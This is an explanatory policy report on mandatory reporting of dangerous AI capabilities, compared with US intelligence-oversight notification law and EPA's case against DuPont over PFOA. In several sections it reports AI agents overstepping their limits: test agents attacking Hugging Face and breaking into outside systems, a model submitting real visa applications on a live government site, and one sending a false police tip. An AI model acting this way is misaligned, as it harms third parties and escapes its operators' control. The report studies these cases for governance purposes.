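# Mandatory reporting of dangerous AI capabilities to governments and legislatures, and how it is enforced

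## What must be reported, by whom and to whom

Mandatory reporting rules require AI developers to tell a government body when they find that a model could materially help cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evidence of such a capability, usually from a test, is called a dangerous-capability finding. The United States imposed a reporting duty by executive order in 2023 and reversed it in January 2025, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Congress and the White House returned to the issue in 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into outside computer systems. By then, several US states and the European Union had passed their own laws. The rules differ widely in what triggers a report, who receives it and what happens to a company that fails to report.

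On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

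No US federal statute named anyone who had to be told of this. On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to change that, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His press release, which ran in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". OpenAI promised to "work with relevant government agencies" on testing Astra, but it cited no duty to notify them and did not say that any agency had already been told. California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act impose their own duties, each with its own trigger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

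### Why the developer usually knows first

A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can currently do, but definitions differ on which models qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for computing power. The 2023 US order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A count of operations is easier to check, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Under a capability definition, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the reporting duty applies to it.

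In a capability evaluation, testers set the model tasks and score its performance. In a red-team test, people or automated attackers try to make the model behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company used these methods. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser, and it produced an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web page file.

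All of this happened inside the company, on a model that outsiders could not yet use. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting, concludes that a developer could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

The developer's knowledge is also limited. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating capabilities "nascent" and notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light after a system is in use. A finding is therefore seldom a clear yes or no. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the threshold, and on 1 September it made a firm judgement that Astra did. Legislators have to decide which kind of finding triggers the duty to report. A seven-day deadline would have required a report by 14 August if it ran from the first finding, but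 not until 8 September, five days after the release, if it ran from the second.

### Capability, incident and risk assessment

A capability is something a model could do, an incident is something that has happened, and a risk assessment is the developer's judgement of how much danger remains after accounting for its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives examples of the first two: the possible capability of Astra and, "separately", the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that attack.

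A law that covers only incidents would have missed the Astra finding, because in August nothing had yet gone wrong with the model. US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that defines a "control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises the definition as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Astra was following instructions when it built exploits for its testers, so its actions would not meet that definition. The two articles of the EU's AI Act that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites, 55 and 73, also require reports only of serious incidents. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, had the same problem. Two years after its launch in 2020, they had a backlog of reports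 that did not meet their criteria for an incident, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate class, "issues", for warnings of harm that has not yet happened.

A law that covers only dangerous capabilities would miss some serious incidents. Between May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. According to Hoefer, its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a live government website and submitted that. Filling in a web form is not a dangerous capability, so only a rule about incidents would require a report that the model had gone beyond its task.

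The risk assessment in the Astra case is OpenAI's statement of 1 September that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI based this partly on a jailbreak test, which measures how well the model resists attempts to talk it out of its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for disallowed help, against 59% for its predecessor. An outsider might dispute whether 91.5% is enough for a model of this kind, but a report of the capability alone would not raise that question. The risk assessment cannot replace the capability finding either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which contains an "aim" to inform governments when a model poses an "unmitigated" risk to public safety. On that wording, a company that considers its own safeguards adequate would have nothing to report, however capable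 the model.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for reporting, already listed all three kinds of information. It put the results of safety evaluations under risk assessments, included near misses under incidents, and listed dangerous capabilities separately, with cyber and biological capabilities among the examples. Its ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. They wanted reports to make risks better known, push developers towards safer practice and give governments enough information to regulate well.

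Under the proposed scheme, developers report details of how they train their models only to government. Information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own. A government body that receives reports should be able to keep them secret, understand them, and act on them impartially. The scheme could be voluntary or required by law. It leaves open whether reports are due a fixed number of days before or after release, or on reaching some threshold of capability or risk.

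### From company to agency to legislature

Information can reach a legislature in two steps. The company first reports to a body in the executive branch (the recipient agency), which then informs the legislature (onward notification). Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, includes both steps. The developer has seven days to report to the Commerce Department and, in the most serious cases, the department has 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs.

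A law can require developers to report to an executive agency without requiring the agency to inform the legislature. Kolt and colleagues name only executive bodies as government recipients and do not explain how a legislature would learn of the reports. An agency with no duty to pass on a report can withhold it, and legislators may not know that it exists.

A third route is for a government body to make the finding itself. In the United States that body is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which the administration renamed in autumn 2026 and now abbreviates CAISSI. No company has to report the result, so its effect depends on what the government does with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Two former government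 officials told the news agency that the centre's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Publication is separate from these routes. OpenAI gave the Astra finding to a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and posted its own account the same day. Legislators could read it like everyone else, but the company decided what to include, and publication alone gave nobody the power to demand further answers. An overseer (a legislature, committee, regulator or inspector general with authority to check on a company or agency) can ask for the underlying tests and receive material that would be reckless to publish, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw. If the report is confidential, however, the public may learn nothing from it.

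### The parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting duty, whether it falls on an AI developer, a chemical company or an intelligence agency, has to settle the following points.

| Part | What the law must settle |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Which organisations must report, and about which models or activities |
| Trigger | Which capability, incident or risk assessment sets off the duty, and how certain the evidence must be |
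| Deadline | How long the organisation has, and from what moment |
| Recipient | Which agency or overseer receives the report |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see it, and for what purposes the government may use it |
| Onward notification | Whether and when the recipient must inform the legislature |
| Check on completeness | How anyone can discover what the report leaves out |
| Penalty | What follows from silence, delay or a false report |

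A reporting deadline means little unless the law specifies when it starts. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. The notice came fairly soon after detection but more than two months after the event, and the police complained of the delay.

An official demand can also leave most details of a reporting duty unspecified. On 9 October 2026 the White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It is hard to call the demand a legal reporting duty, however, because the statement specified no penalty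 or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), and eight days later the head of the task force described mandatory reporting requirements as still under consideration (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

Outside security auditors could check whether companies' reports are complete. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, has suggested having such auditors report to company boards, with the government able to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Having auditors report to the board does not settle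 what the legislature will be told.

### Why legislators want the reports, and the case against

Legislators need such information to write law in time. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems that frontier AI is built on. Legislators also decide what agencies can spend. The US testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a committee that never sees the findings is poorly placed to judge whether that is enough. Reports also help a legislature check the executive by asking what an agency knew and what it did about it.

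However, passing reports on to more recipients increases the risk of leaks, and an account of how a model attacks a browser is useful to an attacker. Developers also fear exposing trade secrets. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose leaving model architecture, training methods and data out of incident reports to competitors, and letting a company disclose some dangerous capabilities only to selected agencies.

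Candid reporting exposes a company to legal risk, because a good report sets out what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Kolt and colleagues suggest protection from liability that arises out of reporting. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, preferred a confidential, voluntary system run by a standards agency without enforcement powers, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. Such a system may bring in reports from companies already inclined to make them, but it would not let the government compel the others to report.

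*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting adverse events need not burden companies much, because they report only when an event occurs and the law can require less paperwork for minor ones. This argument is reasonable for incidents but weaker for capabilities, because companies have to test for and document those before any harm occurs, and may have to do so again for every new model.

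Kolt and colleagues also raise the objection that seems hardest to answer, which is that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. An incident often has a victim or a witness. Some of the agent breakouts of 2026 became public only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But a capability in an unreleased model may have no outside witness, and a company that runs no test has no finding to report, so a penalty for failing to report does not reach it. Unless the law also requires testing or gives an outside tester access to the model, the duty will fall most heavily on the developers that test most rigorously.

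## US intelligence agencies: the duty to inform Congress and how it was evaded

For decades, US law has required the President and the intelligence agencies to keep one committee in each house of Congress informed of secret work, including work that has gone wrong. This is the second step of a reporting duty, from the executive branch to the legislature. Officials have nevertheless hidden operations from those committees or told only a few of their members. The law sets no penalty for failing to inform the committees, although several officials were charged with lying about what they had concealed.

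### From atomic energy to intelligence

Congress first used the wording of this duty in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee also had sole jurisdiction over nuclear bills and saw restricted data that other committees could not. The study attributes much of the committee's power to personalities and circumstances, so the same words in another statute might not have the same effect.

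Between 1955 and early 1965, members of Congress introduced an average of more than twenty resolutions per Congress for a watchdog committee on intelligence, according to the CIA's *Watchdog Committee Question*. The executive branch opposed the idea, but not publicly. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, using the atomic energy wording in its charter, and the House set up its own committee a year later. When Congress abolished the joint atomic committee in 1977, it preserved the duty by requiring the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to inform the ordinary committees on the same terms.

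The phrase entered the National Security Act through the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), traces the wording to section 202 of the 1946 Act and explains that agencies must volunteer information as well as answer requests. Otherwise, committees would have to ask about programmes they had never heard of. The 1980 Act also replaced the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, under which as many as eight committees received reports of CIA covert operations. The new law limited these reports to the two intelligence committees, but normally required them before an operation began.

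### What the law requires now

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to keep the two congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it. Under the section, an activity can start without the committees' approval.

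Section 3092 of the U.S. Code places a similar duty on agency heads for everything other than covert action. They must report significant intelligence failures in writing, giving the facts and explaining why each failure matters. In 1980 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave as examples major errors of analysis and breakdowns in technical collection systems. An agency must report such failures even if it broke no law and nobody outside the agency has noticed.

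Agency heads must report all this only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. But under Section 3091, officials have no authority to withhold information from the committees merely because it is classified. The committee tried to reconcile the two provisions in its 1980 report with a hypothetical case. An ally has a spy in the cabinet of "Ruritania" and shares his information on condition that only the President and the CIA director learn who he is. The committees would not ask for his name, but they would have every right to it if the information proved to be a Ruritanian fabrication and harmed the United States.

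Covert action has stricter rules. It is activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, excluding activity whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, the President must first determine that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He records this in a written finding, where he also names the agencies involved and discloses whether outsiders will take a significant part. In an emergency he can decide first and complete the finding within 48 hours, but he cannot approve an action after the fact. He then has three ways to inform Congress.

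| Form of notice | Who learns of the action | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval and before the action starts |
| Limited, in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests | The chair and senior minority member of each committee and the two party leaders in each house, with written reasons for leaving out the rest | Before the action starts |
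| Delayed | Both intelligence committees, with reasons for the lack of prior notice | "In a timely fashion" |

The eight congressional leaders who receive limited notice are known as the Gang of Eight. Congress created the limited notice option after President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, proposed telling a smaller group so that at least somebody in Congress would know. The sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to tell the full committees. Neither committee appears to have written rules for making that decision.

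In 2009 the House committee tried to move the decision to limit notice from the President to the committees, and the administration threatened a veto. The compromise that became law in 2010 gives the President 180 days to either give all committee members access to the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement explaining why he will not. He can keep sending such statements every 180 days indefinitely. Meanwhile, the other members must receive a general description of the finding and be told that the leaders have been briefed. The President must also keep a record of who received the finding and when.

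### Iran-Contra

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, partly to free Americans whom pro-Iranian groups held hostage in Lebanon. Members of the National Security Council staff used some of the profits to fund the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had barred US intelligence agencies from supporting them.

President Reagan signed the main finding on 17 January 1986. It authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran and directed William Casey, the CIA director, not to report it to Congress until the President told him otherwise. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey signed an agreement with the leaders of the Senate committee, promising them prior notice whenever an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time, but the Iran finding stayed secret.

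The two committees heard nothing for about ten months, until a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales in early November 1986. Casey briefed them on 21 November, and four days later Attorney General Edwin Meese announced that money from the sales had gone to the Contras. The final report of Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair, also describes an earlier shipment in November 1985, made with CIA help but without a finding. Reagan signed one retroactively the next month, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it.

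Walsh charged 14 people. Eleven pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, some of them for tax and fraud offences. Failing to notify Congress of a covert action was not a crime, so the charges that concerned Congress were for false statements, obstruction and withholding information from its inquiries. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, pleaded guilty to four misdemeanour counts of withholding information. A jury convicted Clair George, who had run the CIA's clandestine operations, of lying to congressional committees.

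Few of these convictions had lasting consequences. Congress had wanted to learn the facts quickly, so it had granted immunity to Poindexter and Oliver North, the staff member who had run much of the operation, to get their testimony. An appeals court overturned their convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, among them McFarlane, George and the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial had not begun.

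### How late is "timely"?

The 1980 Act required delayed notice to arrive "in a timely fashion", so the administration had to explain how a ten-month delay could meet that standard. Charles Cooper, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered on 17 December 1986 in the opinion *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)*. He read "in a timely fashion" to mean as soon as the President judges that disclosure will not interfere with the operation's success, which left the President "virtually unfettered discretion". He rejected a fixed period because some operations would outlast it. He added that several related operations might count as one undertaking, in which case notice could wait until the last of them was over.

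Cooper conceded in a footnote that he had written under time pressure and had not covered every argument on both sides. One argument against him was in the legislative history. The main reporting duty in the 1980 Act was subject to the constitutional authorities of each branch, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had reported that the duty of timely notice was expressly free of that condition. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, had told the Senate that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but not timely notice. Cooper quoted Huddleston and still concluded that the President could wait. His reading is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, because a President who expects Congress to object to an operation can always regard telling Congress as a threat to the operation's success.

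Senator William Cohen pressed the next administration on a 48-hour limit for notifying Congress. In *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989), a White House lawyer forwarded a draft reply by William Barr, Cooper's successor. Barr read the 1986 opinion as allowing delayed notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, for as long as they lasted. President Bush's eventual letter (White House, 1989) promised notice "within a few days" in the rare cases when he did not give prior notice. He wrote that any longer delay would rest on his constitutional powers.

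Congress rewrote the law in August 1991. It required written findings, banned retroactive ones and extended the requirement from the CIA to every part of the government, so the National Security Council staff could no longer be used to avoid it. The law did not specify how soon notice had to be given to count as "timely". The Congressional Research Service recounts that the lawmakers who negotiated the final text recorded their view that it meant within a few days, but admitted that they could not by statute stop a President from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. The Act therefore sets a 48-hour limit for putting an emergency decision in writing but no fixed limit for telling Congress about it. Representative Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would set the Commerce Department the kind of fixed deadline that the 1991 law lacks.

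### The CIA detention programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated some of them with methods including waterboarding. In 2014 the Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its study of the programme, which was based on the CIA's own records. According to the study, the agency began using these methods in August 2002 and first briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees in September. Bob Graham, then the Senate committee's chairman, asked for more information. The CIA did not respond, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January 2003.

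For the next four years the CIA told only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee about the programme and declined to answer other members' questions about interrogation. The full committee received its first briefing on 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

The study also found that much of what the CIA told Congress was inaccurate. The agency understated how many people it had held, claiming fewer than 100. Its accounts of how interrogators applied the techniques and what intelligence they gained often conflicted with its own records. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed", although several senators had written to him with concerns.

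In its June 2013 response, the CIA admitted failings in the programme and errors in some of its statements, but rejected the conclusion that it had systematically and intentionally misled Congress. A group of Republican committee members argued in a dissenting report that the agency had on the whole tried to keep Congress informed, and criticised the study's staff for not interviewing the officials concerned. These objections carry some weight on intent, which is difficult to establish from documents alone. Even so, the CIA told most committee members about the programme only when the public learned of it.

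It is unclear which notification rule applied to the detention programme. Dennis Blair, while awaiting confirmation as director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the programme had not been a covert action and should not have gone through limited notice, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. That would place it under the general duty to inform the committees, which has no exception for informing only a small group of leaders. Agencies have nonetheless made one in practice. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes oral briefings on sensitive activities other than covert action, which agencies typically give only to the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules appear to provide for these briefings.

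### What a briefed member could not do

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, ran another programme under restricted notice. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency*, President Bush authorised the NSA shortly after the 2001 attacks to intercept communications into and out of the United States by people linked to al Qaeda. Blair said this programme was not a covert action either.

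In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that without staff or lawyers he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. Representative Jane Harman, another of the few members briefed, raised the same problem with the President in January 2006, after the programme had become public. She wrote that members in such briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

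Supporters of limited notice reply that the leaders still have some power. Representative Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, told a newspaper that he had at least once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed. A senior member who already understands the problem may well be able to do that. It is harder when the judgement depends on surveillance law or technical detail, as it would with a finding about an AI model's ability to break into computers. A leader who heard such a finding without an expert in the room would struggle to tell whether the tests were adequate.

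### The constitutional argument

In his 1986 opinion for the Justice Department, Cooper argued that the Constitution, by vesting the executive power in the President, gives him broad authority over foreign affairs, and that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations lie at the core of that authority. He relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in its foreign relations. He argued that Congress may investigate only to help it carry out its own functions, so it cannot investigate decisions that belong exclusively to the President. He added that Congress cannot use the budget to make the President give up a constitutional power in return for money.

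The practical argument for delaying notice is that secrets leak and some decisions cannot wait. William Colby, a former CIA director, gave the Senate committee the example of a cable that arrives in the middle of the night and needs an answer within three hours. That example supports a delay until morning, or perhaps of a few days, but not a delay of ten months.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence replied in its 1980 report that the Constitution does not mention intelligence but does give Congress power to declare war, make rules for the armed forces, pass laws for carrying out the government's powers and control spending. Congress cannot use these powers sensibly without knowing what the government is doing. A duty to notify also restricts the President less than a duty to obtain consent, which the Act expressly avoided imposing. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, testified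 that the committees' reviews of covert action had influenced how the agency carried it out, and that the influence had been "absolutely" beneficial.

Congress has the stronger argument on the general duty to inform, though not necessarily on every detail or deadline. *Curtiss-Wright* concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorised, and Cooper acknowledged that others had treated the Court's broader remarks as not binding for that reason. Senator Jacob Javits told the Senate in 1980 that the courts had never definitively resolved the question and that both sides were reserving their positions.

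Even on Cooper's view, Congress can usually show a proper need for information from the departments it regulates and funds. He based his case for secrecy on foreign affairs, so it would not readily extend to a report an AI company files with the Commerce Department about its own model. His argument might fit better if an administration planned to use the model's abilities in an operation abroad.

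### Enforcement

Section 3093 prescribes no fine, criminal charge or automatic loss of funds for a President who fails to notify Congress. In November 1986, *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* (Kurtz, 1986) reported in the *Washington Post* that the law offered no way to penalise a President for failing to report a covert action on time. Later amendments made the duty more precise but did not add a penalty.

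The Hughes-Ryan amendment barred spending on a CIA covert operation "unless and until" the President had reported it to Congress in a timely fashion. The 1980 Act removed that condition. Section 3094 of the U.S. Code now bars agencies from spending money on a covert action without a presidential finding, but it does not make spending conditional on every finding being delivered to Congress. The CIA can pay for a new operation from a contingency reserve, though the section requires the CIA director to notify Congress before using the reserve for a significant intelligence activity. Cooper argued in 1986 that the President could also withhold this notice whenever he was entitled to withhold notice of the operation itself.

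The reserve still gives Congress some leverage, because the CIA generally has to ask for more money each year. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if the eight leaders opposed an operation, they could persuade the committees not to refill the reserve. They would have to tell the committees enough to explain why, and they could not oppose an operation they had not heard about. Since 2022, Congress has barred the head of an intelligence agency from establishing a controlled access programme, one with special limits on who may know of it, before notifying congressional leaders and the relevant committees.

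Committees can also issue subpoenas. An intelligence employee can bring a complaint to an inspector general, although in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld one such complaint from Congress. Criminal law mainly covers what officials say once questioning starts. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to a committee during an investigation or review. The offence also covers hiding an important fact through a trick or scheme, but prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. The National Security Act places its notification duties on the President and agency heads, so a subordinate who knows of an unreported operation and says nothing may have broken no criminal law.

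## Chemical companies: the duty to report hazards and the DuPont case

A US chemical company that learns its product may be dangerous has to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and EPA can seek a fine for every day the company stays silent. Congress created this duty in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA managers, reports that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, including a rare liver cancer in workers who handled vinyl chloride. The duty is closer to one on AI developers than the intelligence laws are, because it concerns what a private company learns about its own product. In the DuPont case, an important finding about the chemical PFOA took almost 20 years to reach EPA, which got it from a lawyer in a lawsuit against the company.

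### What a company must report, and when

Section 8(e) applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They must inform EPA's Administrator immediately, unless they know that the Administrator already has the information. EPA's guidance allows 30 calendar days. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, companies must report emergency contamination by telephone at once but have 90 days to report other contamination. Section 8(e) does not require them to report to anyone besides EPA, including Congress.

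The duty to report can apply to individual employees and officials as well as to the company. According to *Substantial risk notice*, a J. J. Keller compliance guide, EPA lets a company take over responsibility for submitting what these individuals find.

Preliminary evidence can be reportable. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. A company has to weigh an effect's seriousness against its likelihood, and the more serious the effect, the less the amount of exposure matters. For cancer and birth defects, EPA presumes exposure. A significant increase in tumours in an animal study is therefore reportable even if the chemical is still in research and the company believes nobody is exposed to it. EPA had found companies discounting such results after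 weighing them against other evidence, and it told them to report the results before doing that weighing.

The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day until January 1997, then $27,500, and it had reached $32,500 by September 2004. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement, describes how the agency applied these penalties. If a company's failure to report had directly disrupted EPA's ability to deal with a serious risk, EPA's policy was to seek the maximum for every day. Otherwise it generally sought a thirtieth of that.

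### The audit programme of the 1990s

By 1991 EPA suspected that companies were holding many studies they should have reported, so it offered them a one-time settlement. A company that signed up would search its files and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return EPA would give up all other civil claims over the late reporting of those studies. A company official had to certify that the final report was complete. EPA warned that it intended to pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

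The first version of the agreement required participants to accept that each study they submitted was a violation. EPA later dropped this requirement, so participants neither admitted nor denied a violation (EPA 1991).

Several companies paid the full $1 million, according to Nakayama. At the published rates, a company had to hand over at least 67 studies of effects in humans, or 167 of other kinds, to owe that much. Companies may have included some borderline studies, because $6,000 was a cheap way to remove the risk of a daily fine. Even so, large companies had evidently withheld dozens of relevant studies since the law was passed. EPA could not have discovered this from the reports it was already receiving.

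### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In March 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned that the chemical appeared to have damaged the eyes of unborn rats, although later studies could not reproduce the defect. By May, DuPont had the results of blood tests on eight pregnant employees. One woman had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and the umbilical cord blood of her baby, born healthy in April, contained 0.055, which showed that the chemical had crossed the placenta. In March 1982 DuPont sent data to EPA showing that PFOA also crossed the placenta in rats, but it did not send the human result.

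DuPont also tested drinking water near the plant, and in 1984 it found PFOA in public supplies in West Virginia and Ohio. In June 1991 it set itself a guideline of 1 part per billion for drinking water. Samples from home taps that year contained up to 3.9 parts per billion.

DuPont had at least two opportunities to tell EPA about the blood tests. It joined the audit programme and settled its section 8(e) violations under it in 1996, but did not disclose the 1981 results. In 1997 EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit, and DuPont left the results out of its reply.

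In January 2000 a DuPont lawyer wrote to General Electric that the company had considered whether it had to report the contamination and decided it did not. Her reasons were that 3M had already sent EPA toxicology studies and that DuPont had told EPA's waste programme about PFOA in local supply wells. In its later complaint, EPA called these reasons misleading because 3M's studies did not include the human blood results, and DuPont's statement about the wells gave the impression that the pollution was over and that DuPont was buying up the affected area.

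Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over the contaminated water, obtained DuPont's documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to EPA on 6 March 2001. DuPont had given the blood results to opposing lawyers more than five months earlier. Without the lawsuit, EPA might have waited much longer for this information.

### Eight counts and $16.5 million

EPA filed a complaint with three counts in July 2004 and added a fourth in December. During settlement talks DuPont delivered 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three animal studies that it thought DuPont should have reported. These and a further set of blood tests brought the total to eight counts. Seven were under section 8(e), and the other, Count 3, concerned the waste permit.

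| Count | What DuPont failed to submit, according to EPA | Date of the data | How EPA received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood results showing that PFOA crossed the human placenta | 1981 | From Bilott, 2001 |
| 2 | Contamination of drinking water in homes | From 1984 | From Bilott, 2001 |
| 3 | The 1981 blood results, which EPA had requested in 1997 | 1981 | From Bilott, 2001 |
| 4 | Raised PFOA levels in the blood of 12 local residents | 2004 | From Bilott, 2004 |
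| 5 | Raised PFOA levels in the blood of 10 other residents | 2002 | From DuPont, 2004 |
| 6–8 | Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | 1997 | From DuPont, 2004–05 |

DuPont settled in December 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of projects, $16.5 million in total, without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would spend $5 million studying whether nine of its products break down into PFOA and $1.25 million on safer chemistry teaching in local schools. DuPont's general counsel, Stacey Mobley, said in CBS News' *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine* that the company could have fought for several years but wanted to put the case behind it.

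DuPont's penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained. But EPA calculated that Count 1 alone, at the maximum daily penalty for 7,204 days, could in theory have cost DuPont $183.8 million. The cash penalty for all eight counts was less than 6% of that, or about $1,400 for each day that EPA went without the blood results. Nakayama noted that, given DuPont's size, its ability to pay was not in question.

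He defended the discount by citing the risks EPA faced in court. No administrative judge had ever awarded EPA the full daily maximum under section 8(e). DuPont was ready to argue that the human result merely confirmed the rat data the company had already submitted. If a judge agreed that the omission had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the figure for Count 1 would fall to $6.1 million.

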